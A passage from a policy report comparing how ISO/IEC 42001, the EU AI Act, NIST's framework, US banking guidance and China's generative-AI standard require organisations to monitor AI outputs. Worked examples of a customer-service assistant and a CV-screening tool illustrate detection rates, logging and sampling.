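Clause 10.2 requires an organisation to control and correct any "nonconformity", deal with the consequences, look for the cause and find out whether similar problems exist. A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, and clause 3.14 defines a requirement broadly, as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". Customers surely expect a company's assistant to state its refund deadline correctly. On this reading, each false deadline is a nonconformity, and the company must correct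 it, compensate where appropriate and search for other customers who received the same answer.

That would be a substantial duty to respond, but it has two limits. Clause 4.2 lets the organisation decide which expectations it will address through its management system, so it can try to exclude the accuracy of individual answers. The duty to react under clause 10.2 also has practical force only once somebody knows about an error, and the clause does not require the organisation to find errors.

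The larger difficulty is that clauses 8.1 and 8.3 both rely on "effectiveness", which clause 3.13 measures against the organisation's own plan. A company that planned to catch 90 per cent of bad answers cannot call its monitor effective merely because it ran every day, but the standard does not require the company to plan for that result. The standard does require AI objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable" (clause 6.2), but none of them has to concern detecting bad outputs.

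Two smaller wording choices weaken the clauses further. If a control does not achieve its intended results, clause 8.1 requires the organisation only to consider corrective action, not to take it. A note to the definition of "control" also states that controls may not always have the intended effect. This is true of any safeguard, but it means that a weak monitor still counts as a control.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) reach a similar but harsher verdict in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They use their own judgement to score how far several laws and standards cover each layer of an AI system, from 0 for no provision to 3 for a specific and enforceable duty. ISO/IEC 42001 gets 1 for outputs, which means indirect or voluntary coverage. That is about right for a company whose plan doesn't rely on output monitoring, but 2 seems fairer if the plan does, because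 clauses 8.1 and 8.3 then impose a general duty. Their explanation of the low score is persuasive in both cases: a management system governs an organisation's processes, whereas control over a single action is a property of the AI system.

### Two set-ups that conform

Two versions of the customer-service company show how much discretion the standard allows. Both use the same assistant, which gives 500 bad answers a day, and have the policies, staff training and internal audits that the other clauses require.

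**The live monitor.** The company rates dangerous advice as an unacceptable risk and false statements about its policies as a serious one. Its objective is to flag 90 per cent of bad answers and to correct or withdraw those within ten minutes. It logs every answer and the documents the assistant retrieved. A second model scores each answer, holds back doubtful ones on dangerous subjects and sends other alerts to a reviewer on duty day and night. Each month, a tester from another department feeds 200 known bad answers through the live service. One month the monitor flags only 170 of them, or 85 per cent. The company looks for the cause, adjusts the monitor, repeats the test and reports both results to management.

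The company rates false policy statements as a moderate risk and dangerous advice as unlikely. Its treatment plan includes an instruction telling the assistant to stick to the company's web pages, a disclaimer, a complaints form and a review every three months. The logs record the time of each exchange and any technical error. The company's objective is for fewer than one answer in 1,000 to lead to a recorded error or complaint. Suppose the assistant gives 9 million answers in 90 days, 45,000 of them are bad, and customers complain about one bad answer in 50. The company receives 900 complaints, and the logs contain another 3,000 technical errors. At the quarterly review, the total of 3,900 is well below the limit of 9,000, so management accepts the remaining risk.

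The true rate of bad answers is five in 1,000, five times the ceiling. The company meets its objective only because few customers complain. The table shows whether the quarterly review breaches the standard.

| Provision | What the company must do | How the quarterly review complies | What would make it a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.6 | Define and document how it operates the system | A procedure describes the error counts and the review | The company has no such procedure |
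| A.6.2.8 | Determine when to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use | The logs record times and technical errors | The company decides against logs for the live service |
| A.8.3 | Provide a way to report adverse impacts | Customers can use the complaints form | The form does not work |
| 8.1 | Implement its controls and monitor their effectiveness | The review takes place and the total is below the ceiling | Staff skip the review, or ignore a total above the ceiling |
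| 8.3 | Carry out the treatment plan and verify that it works | The total is the plan's chosen measure of success | The plan promises to prevent dangerous answers, which the total cannot verify |
| 9.1 | Choose what to measure and use methods that give valid results | The figures are a valid count of recorded errors and complaints | The company presents them as a measure of accuracy |
| 10.2 | Correct nonconformities and look for similar ones | Staff correct the errors that customers report | Complaints sit unread until the end of the quarter |

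As described, the quarterly review breaches none of these provisions. It is most open to challenge under clauses 8.3 and 9.1, where a determined auditor could ask how counting complaints verifies that an instruction and a disclaimer keep customers from mixing the wrong cleaning products. The company would have no good answer if its plan claimed that these measures prevent it. It would have a better answer if the plan claimed only that they reduce the risk and a manager had accepted the remaining risk. An auditor could also use clause 6.1.2 to challenge the rating of dangerous advice as unlikely, since the company has never looked at a sample of answers. That challenge is fair, but it concerns the risk assessment, and the company could meet it by finding better evidence for the rating or by raising the rating and accepting the higher risk.

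The comparison also shows a perverse incentive. The company with the live monitor scored 85 per cent, so it has missed its objective and must at least consider corrective action. The company with the quarterly review has met its objective, although it learns of only 2 per cent of its bad answers, most of them too late to help the customer. A manager who wants an audit with few findings therefore has a reason to set easy objectives. Clause 10.1 works against this by requiring continual improvement of the management system, but it doesn't specify how fast. A fall in complaints from 900 to 850 would look like improvement even if the only change was that more customers had given up complaining.

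### The European edition

ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026. According to the European foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the text on 13 March "without any modification" and gave national standards bodies until September to adopt it. The European version, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, therefore has the same requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should") as the international one.

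This adoption did not make ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard, one that creates a legal presumption of compliance with EU law. A standard creates that presumption only once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the AI Act. The catalogue entry for the Irish edition, NSAI's *Information technology* (2026), warns buyers to check for the citation. Darapaneni and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that ISO/IEC 42001 is not harmonised. That month, EN 18286, a separate quality-management standard written for the AI Act, did gain this status, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation.

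Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a company accused of negligence could offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of due care, though it would not show that any particular system is safe or lawful. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, found that the standard provides a foundation for the Act's management duties but does not cover all of them. Pötsch proposed a German national standard, based on ISO/IEC 42001, that would make the technical controls more concrete. The proposal's outline calls for continuous monitoring of AI applications but does not specify how well the monitoring must perform.

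Laws can also make the standard more demanding. Clause 5.2 requires top management to commit to meeting applicable requirements, and clause 6.2 requires the organisation to take them into account in its objectives. If a law required a certified company to catch a stated share of bad answers, an objective based on counting complaints would no longer be enough, and the company would have to plan to meet the legal figure.

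## What the EU AI Act requires once a system is in use

The EU AI Act does not specify what share of bad outputs a monitor must catch. But its duties on high-risk AI systems are harder to satisfy with a written procedure alone than the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are. Article 72, for example, requires the company that built such a system to keep collecting evidence about how well it works.

### Which systems the duties cover

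The law firm Cooley lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields in Annex III of the Act. A separate high-risk group, under Annex I, is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and draws up a shortlist for a recruiter, who makes the final choice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes tools of this kind. They fall under Annex III, which expressly includes systems meant to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The software company is the provider, and a retailer that uses the tool to hire staff is the deployer.

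The retailer receives 10,000 applications a month. The tool shortlists 1,000 people, of whom 960 are suitable, and rejects 9,000, of whom 300 are suitable. It therefore makes 340 mistakes a month, and 300 of them deny a suitable applicant an interview.

The high-risk rules normally don't cover the customer-service assistant, so they don't require the company to check what it tells customers, even though its advice on cleaning products could do more physical harm than a CV score. Since August 2026, the Act has required disclosure that a chatbot is an AI system. The developer of the general-purpose model that the assistant runs on has separate duties.

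Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If a bank's assistant also assessed whether customers qualified for a loan, it would probably become high-risk. A provider can argue that its tool is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task, perhaps converting CVs into a common layout. Cooley notes that such a provider must still register the tool in an EU database.

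### Risk management and logs

Article 9 of the amended Act requires the provider to run a risk-management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluate any further risks that appear in its post-market monitoring data. The article uses monitoring results but does not itself require anyone to detect problems, so the 300 wrongful rejections would go unevaluated if nobody noticed them.

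The Act requires the provider to adopt measures against the risks it identified at the start, but this requirement does not cover risks that monitoring reveals later. This small gap in the drafting is probably harmless, because a risk revealed by monitoring is a known risk at the next review.

Article 9 also contains the Act's nearest equivalent to a pass mark. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds, though they must suit the system's purpose. For the CV tool, a threshold might be that it rejects no more than a quarter of suitable applicants. In the example, it rejects 300 out of 1,260, or 24 per cent, so it passes. The test measures how the tool performs, but not whether anyone would catch its mistakes later.

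Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment. For most Annex III systems, the provider assesses its own compliance. Similarly, under ISO/IEC 42001, managers accept the remaining risk. The Act leaves less discretion, however, because it requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design.

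For the recording step of the monitoring chain, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, support post-market monitoring and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result.

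No such list exists for the CV tool, and Article 12 does not mention outputs. But the Act states what the logs are for, so a provider would have a weaker argument than under ISO/IEC 42001 for logging only times and error codes. Nobody could find a wrongly rejected applicant from those records. The non-binding *Records guide* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests recording the system's outputs, the model version and any alerts. In its example, a staff-promotion tool also logs each candidate's scores and the reasons for the final decision.

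Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. A retailer that recruits graduates once a year, for example, would need to keep them longer to compare one intake with the next.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can settle a question of fact, such as whether a human was able to intervene, only if it contains the facts on which the answer depends. The CV tool's log may show that the tool rejected an applicant at 2.14 a.m. and that an email went out a second later, but it does not show whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop the email. Janssen concludes that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that human oversight was possible. The argument rests on logic. Janssen has designed an experiment with three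 panels of experts to test it, but the paper reports no results.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. These people must be able to monitor the system, detect and address anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system safely. The requirement covers response as well as detection, so a provider whose tool offered no way to reverse a rejection would have trouble complying.

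But Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. It requires the provider to make checking possible where "appropriate and proportionate", but doesn't specify how many outputs anyone must check. The exception is again remote biometric identification. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, unless the law treats this as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. This rule requires a human check on each output that leads to action, and the Act has no comparable rule for CV screening.

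The design of the CV tool determines which mistakes a recruiter can find. If its screen shows only the shortlist, a careful recruiter can pick out the 40 unsuitable people on it. The 300 wrongly rejected applicants are among 9,000 whom the recruiter never sees, so the recruiter can catch at most 40 of the 340 mistakes, or 12 per cent. A provider could raise that limit by mixing some rejected applications into the recruiter's queue without marking them. Article 14 gives providers a reason to do so, since overseers cannot detect anomalies they cannot see, but it does not mention any particular technique.

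Recruiters may also trust the tool too much. Article 14 calls this automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the resulting division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider can easily make recruiters aware of the bias by putting a warning in the manual. A better test of effective oversight would be to give recruiters some applications that the tool has scored wrongly and count how many they correct.

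### Accuracy through the life cycle

The duty in Article 15 looks more like an outcome-based requirement than any other duty on high-risk systems. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life cycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metric used in the instructions for use, but the law leaves the figure to the provider.

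The choice of metric makes a large difference. The CV tool's provider could truthfully declare that 96 per cent of the people it shortlists are suitable. AESIA's *Post market monitoring guideline* (2025) uses the same percentage for its promotion tool, and warns that the figure leaves out mistakes about employees the tool did not recommend. A retailer who read only that figure would not learn that the CV tool rejects almost a quarter of suitable applicants.

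If the share of suitable people on the shortlist falls from the declared 96 per cent to 85 per cent because the retailer has started hiring for new kinds of job, the provider has a compliance problem under the consistency requirement. It can discover the problem only by measuring the tool in use. AESIA also recommends keeping a history of results. If the minimum is 98 per cent, a system that scores 99.8, 99.6 and 99.2 per cent in successive tests passes every time, and only the history shows the decline.

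Systems that keep learning can end up training on their own outputs. In AESIA's example, a promotion tool favours employees with certain characteristics, the company promotes them, and the developers retrain the tool on those promotions, which strengthens its original bias. Article 15 requires providers to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. AESIA's remedy is to retrain the tool on a control sample of employees selected by human experts.

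The weak point in Article 15 is the word "appropriate". The Act only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis that draws on machine-learning research, is one attempt to prepare for them. Until such methods exist, an authority that thinks 24 per cent is too many wrongful rejections will have to argue this case by case.

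A provider may also lack the information it needs. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examined recruitment tools built on another company's language model. The provider of such a tool is responsible for complying with the high-risk rules but may be unable to get the technical details it needs to demonstrate compliance, before or after release. If the language model's developer updates the model, the tool's scores could change suddenly even though the tool's provider has altered nothing. Measuring outputs directly is therefore more important, and the provider can do this without knowing how the model works.

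### The provider's procedures and the deployer's eyes

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system with written policies, procedures and instructions. This is a process requirement, and much of it is paperwork, but its wording is stronger than the "define and document" of control A.6.2.6 in ISO/IEC 42001. The quality management system must ensure compliance with the Act and include the "setting-up, implementation and maintenance" of post-market monitoring, so a provider that writes a monitoring plan but never collects any data is in breach.

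Article 17 also requires the provider to set out how often it will test the system, including after development, and who is responsible for what. Smaller firms may do this in proportion to their size, but they must still be as rigorous as compliance requires.

Article 26 requires the retailer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The retailer must also monitor the tool's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". This is the Act's most direct duty to watch a system while it runs, but the provider largely determines what it involves. The retailer must re-read 300 rejected applications a month if the instructions require it, but if they require only a check that the software is online, looking at a dashboard may be enough. A provider that wants to sell its tool as labour-saving has a reason to keep the instructions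 light. Banks and other financial institutions with their own governance rules under EU law fulfil the monitoring duty by following those rules.

Article 26 is stricter about how deployers respond to risks. A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when used according to the instructions, must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Few provisions in ISO/IEC 42001 are as explicit. However, the duty applies when the system itself seems risky, and one bad output does not necessarily show that. A recruiter who notices one wrongly rejected applicant may simply put that person back on the list. The retailer must suspend the tool once it has reason to suspect a pattern, for example that the tool gives lower scores to women who have taken parental leave, but it may never have a reason if it does not review rejections.

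Applicants can help a little with detection. Article 26 requires the retailer to tell them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, so a rejected applicant knows that the system may have made a mistake. But applicants do not see who got the interviews, so they have little chance of spotting a pattern.

### Does post-market monitoring reach single outputs?

Article 72 requires the provider to have a post-market monitoring system that suits the technology and is proportionate to the risks. The monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system still complies with the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs, human oversight and accuracy.

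The word "actively" rules out some arrangements that ISO/IEC 42001 permits. The company that reviewed its assistant every three months by counting complaints and technical errors met that standard. A provider that monitored the CV tool the same way would probably breach Article 72, since it would be waiting for data to arrive. Counting complaints and errors would also reveal almost nothing about the tool's accuracy, because the 300 wrongly rejected applicants cannot know that they deserved an interview.

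The Act is less clear about whether the provider must look at individual outputs as they appear. On a narrow reading, Article 72 requires only a review of aggregate performance. The Act defines performance as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. That ability belongs to the system as a whole, and a single output, such as the rejection of one applicant, is weak evidence about it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) likewise describes post-market monitoring as a way to track continued compliance after a formal assessment.

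Three other points support this reading. Article 72 provides for deployers to supply some of the data, and a provider cannot see the scores as they appear if a retailer runs the CV tool on its own computers. The Act already gives live oversight to the deployer. The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match shows that legislators could require a check on individual outputs when they wanted one.

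A wider reading starts from the definition of a post-market monitoring system, whose purpose is to identify any need to "immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions". A provider that looks at its data once a quarter could miss an urgent need for three months. If a system can injure someone within minutes, monitoring in proportion to the risk would have to identify such a need within minutes. The provider also has to evaluate accuracy and the effectiveness of human oversight, and it probably could not do either without examining some outputs.

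AESIA's guideline gives the wider reading some support. It recommends continuous monitoring, with automatic alerts when an indicator leaves its expected range and a display that supervisors can follow in real time, as well as regular manual tests of accuracy. But its examples show that a monitor can work in real time without checking whether outputs are correct. In one of them, a smart insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640. The monitor alerts the supervisors, who investigate. This alarm is useful, but it would not go off if the pump made 45 wrong predictions a minute. To catch those, a monitor would need to compare doses with their effects. AESIA's guide to records suggests logging the patient's blood glucose before and after each dose, which would make this possible.

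Speed and detail are therefore separate matters. The pump's alarm is fast but measures only a total, while a recruiter's monthly review of a random sample of rejected CVs is slow but examines individual outputs. Suppose the recruiter re-reads 300 of the 9,000 rejected applications without knowing how the tool scored them. On average the recruiter will find 10 suitable people, which suggests an error rate of about 3.3 per cent among rejections, though with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.6 and 6 per cent. That is precise enough to reveal a serious deterioration, but the review helps few applicants, because about 290 of the 300 suitable people whom the tool rejected that month stay rejected.

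AESIA recommends a similar method for its promotion tool, because it is hard to tell whether the tool was right to pass over a particular employee. The company would leave a sample of employees to human assessors and compare their decisions with the tool's.

Ferrario gives a case in which tracking accuracy alone would not be enough. A hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, while the hospital's engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy remains stable, but a review of patients' charts finds that the explanations attached to the system's decisions have become useless for discussions with families. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's outputs.

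The most plausible interpretation of Article 72 lies between the two readings. The provider must ensure that someone examines actual outputs, because it cannot evaluate accuracy otherwise, but a sample is enough for many systems. A monthly blind review of rejected applications would probably satisfy Article 72 for the CV tool. The insulin pump needs much faster monitoring. For both systems, Article 72 sets no detection rate, sample size or time limit for acting on what the monitor finds.

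### Serious incidents

Article 73 sets time limits for providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a CV-screening tool rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, that would very likely fall into the last category, but misreading the dates on someone's CV probably would not, even if the person lost out on a job as a result.

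The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

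These deadlines all start when the provider becomes aware of the problem, so they do little to reward good detection. A provider that samples rejected applications every month might discover in March that its tool discriminates, and would then have to report this within 15 days. A competitor whose tool has the same fault, but who takes no samples, might first hear of it from an applicant's lawyer 14 months later. It would also have 15 days to report and could comply with Article 73 just as fully. Only Article 72, which requires active data collection, gives an authority grounds to object to the 14-month delay.

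The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that will help authorities identify harmful patterns. This can only work if providers detect the incidents. The draft also addresses when a provider becomes aware of an incident, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Under a strict interpretation, a provider would count as aware of anything plain from its own logs, which would reduce the advantage of not looking for incidents.

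### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the main wording of Article 72 but changed the timetable and the status of the template for monitoring plans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates.

| Provision | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
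|---|---|---|
| Duties on Annex III systems, such as the CV tool | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Template for the post-market monitoring plan | Binding act due by 2 February 2026 | Guidance due by 2 September 2027 |

The change to the template could matter more for output monitoring than the delay. The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt detailed provisions with a template and a list of the elements every plan must include. That list could have required providers to sample outputs, or to state how quickly they would respond to an alert. The Commission must still publish a template, but now as guidance. An authority may well be suspicious of a plan that departs from it, but the provider can argue that the plan meets Article 72 in another way. Providers of Annex III systems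 will also have only three months between the deadline for the guidance and the start of their duties.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the requirements will cover an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. Cooley adds that the exemption applies by type and model. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without taking on the new duties, provided the design does not materially change. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Tools built on language models change often, so their exemption may be short. However, someone must decide whether an update has made the tool a legally different system, and Ferrario's triage case shows how hard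 that can be.

For AI in regulated products, the Commission may limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where sector-specific law offers equivalent protection. These articles include the rules on risk management, logs, oversight and accuracy. The power does not extend to the monitoring requirements in Article 72, but providers of such products can build those into a monitoring system they already have if the level of protection is equivalent.

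### The European standards

According to Cooley, the Annex III duties were postponed mainly because the harmonised standards were late. Without those standards, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance with words such as "appropriate" and "effectively" with no agreed benchmark. A more exact monitoring requirement is therefore most likely to appear in the standards.

The first draft standard to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS says the draft translates Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. Article 17 covers post-market monitoring, among other subjects. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final version, EN 18286, gained harmonised status in October 2026. CMS explains that a provider gains the presumption of compliance only once the Official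 Journal cites the standard, and only for the legal requirements that the standard's mandatory clauses cover. Because these clauses concern the provider's management system, following them should not be enough to show that the CV tool itself is accurate.

More exact rules on recording and oversight would have to come from other standards. In December 2025, AESIA's guide to records listed two relevant drafts, prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. Article 12 does not specify what the CV tool's logs must contain, but the final versions of these standards might.

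On risk management, the same guide refers readers to two existing international guidelines, ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which fit the Act imperfectly. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Article 9 concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 only narrows this difference, because organisations still set their own risk criteria. If the CV tool rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin and she never finds out, there is almost no risk to the retailer's objectives, but the harm to her still counts in full under the Act.

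## What other AI rules and frameworks require

Like ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, most other texts that call for AI monitoring let an organisation decide how well its monitoring must work. China's standard for generative AI comes closest to an exception because it sets pass rates for a sample of a model's answers to test questions, but its rules for monitoring a live service contain no such figures.

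### Levels that organisations set for themselves

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, and nobody certifies compliance with it. Dhiman calls the framework outcome-based, but "outcome" has a weaker meaning there than in an outcome-based requirement. One of the framework's outcomes, Measure 2.4, is that the system's functionality and behaviour "are monitored when in production". The customer-service company achieves this outcome even if its monitor catches only one in ten bad answers.

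Other outcomes are more demanding. Measure 2.6 calls for safety metrics that reflect real-time monitoring and response times to system failures, so it covers the last step of the monitoring chain. Under Measure 1.2, organisations regularly assess how effective their controls are, and under Measure 2.13 they evaluate the metrics and tests themselves. A company that followed all of this might well run seeded tests, but it would still choose its own pass mark, because under Measure 2.6 it compares the remaining risk with its own risk tolerance. It could also decide not to measure how often its assistant misstates the refund policy, because under Measure 1.1 organisations start with their most significant risks and document the ones they will not or cannot measure.

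NIST has also published a table that matches the framework to a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs Measure 2.6, which includes response times, with the monitoring guidance in Annex B, which sets no time limits. A company relying on the table could easily conclude that its ISO certificate covers response times. Dhiman warns that such tables make the main AI texts look largely interchangeable when they are not.

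In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that, according to Dhiman, identifies twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. One of the risks is confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a model states confidently, such as the assistant's invented refund deadline. The actions are voluntary, like the rest of the framework, but a legislature can give voluntary guidance some legal weight. Colorado's original AI law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence.

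The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it gives developers of general-purpose models detailed guidance on meeting their legally binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which could pose "systemic" risks such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The chapter does not cover harms as small as an invented refund deadline. Developers who sign the code commit to monitoring these models after release, giving independent evaluators access to them and reporting serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard. Each developer defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the result.

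The US government sets stricter consequences for its own agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use and monitor them afterwards, with periodic human review where feasible. The monitoring must be designed to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system or its data. An agency that cannot meet the memorandum's minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

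Agencies have a stronger reason to comply with the memorandum than with a voluntary framework, because they may have to stop using the AI if they don't. But the memorandum doesn't require a particular detection rate or sample size, and agencies largely judge their own compliance. A benefits office that reviewed 20 decisions a year could argue that it had carried out periodic human review.

### Comparing a bank's predictions with what happened

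The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, describes two ways for banks to monitor their statistical models. Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

Suppose a bank's credit model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 450 do. If the bank tolerates errors of up to 20 per cent, this 50 per cent error is a good reason to adjust or rebuild the model. The guidance lets the bank choose the threshold, but the bank can't easily fake the comparison with a well-written procedure.

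A company with a chatbot would find this method much harder to use. The bank finds out whether each borrower repays or defaults, but the company has no comparable way to learn that its assistant has invented a refund deadline unless a customer complains. Even the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, just as the retailer with the CV tool never learns which of the people it rejected were suitable. The results also arrive up to a year after the loan, so the bank can use them to improve the model but not to prevent the loss.

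The current guidance is weaker than the 2011 version it replaced. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the old text told banks to review each model at least once a year and gave their boards specific duties. The new text sets no fixed schedule for reviews. It also says banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, although regulators can still act when poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

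The guidance also doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators. So the guidance covers a bank's credit model but not its customer-service chatbot.

Later in the year, OCC (2026) issued a separate framework to help bank examiners evaluate such systems, including those used in customer service. Its sixteen components include performance monitoring, testing and internal audit. Its aims include evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively" and the bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from failures. This comes close to having government examiners, rather than auditors paid by the bank, check whether the whole monitoring chain works. But the framework offers considerations to guide examiners' judgement,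 so some examiners may test a bank's monitoring more rigorously than others.

### China's pass rates

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect in November 2025. It applies to providers that offer generative AI to the public, and mainly targets services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the process for filing services with the authorities. Its predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), required providers to assess themselves against its provisions and submit the assessment report when they filed.

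The 2025 standard's main requirement for outputs is that at least 90 per cent of the content a model generates must contain none of 31 listed risks. The table gives this pass rate and the others in the standard.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10 per cent of the data of each type | 98 per cent acceptable |
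| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, with software | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 per cent refused |

The 31 risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and danger to people's health, but the list begins with political offences such as inciting others to subvert state power. The pass rates therefore measure censorship as well as safety. The list also includes "false and harmful information", but ordinary inaccuracy counts as a risk only in sensitive services such as medical or financial information, so an invented refund deadline might not count as a failure.

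For the 90 per cent rule, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000 or more. The bank must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each political or discriminatory risk and at least 20 on each of the others, and must be updated at least once a month. The 2024 version required separate 1,000-question samples for human review, keyword search and a classification model. The 2025 standard groups the last two methods together.

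A sample of 1,000 gives a fairly reliable verdict overall. A model that would answer 88 per cent of such questions acceptably has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching the pass mark, while one that would answer 92 per cent acceptably has about a 99 per cent chance. The sample is much less informative about any single risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, only 20 need to concern danger to health. About ten of those would appear in the sample, and a model could fail all ten and still score 99 per cent.

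The pass mark also can't be compared directly with the customer-service company's error rate. The test questions concentrate on the listed risks, whereas most customers want to know where their parcel is, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't show how often a model gives bad answers in ordinary use. It doesn't mean that 10 per cent of the assistant's 100,000 daily answers would be bad, which would be 10,000 a day, 20 times as many as now.

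The 90 per cent rule does not measure monitoring either. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output, before any further processing, so a filter cannot improve the score. Suppose a model answers 85 per cent of the test questions acceptably, and the provider's filter stops two-thirds of the bad answers. Users would then see bad answers to only 5 per cent of the questions, but the model would still fail. A model that scores 91 per cent would pass even if the provider had no filter or monitor, although users would see bad answers to 9 per cent of the questions.

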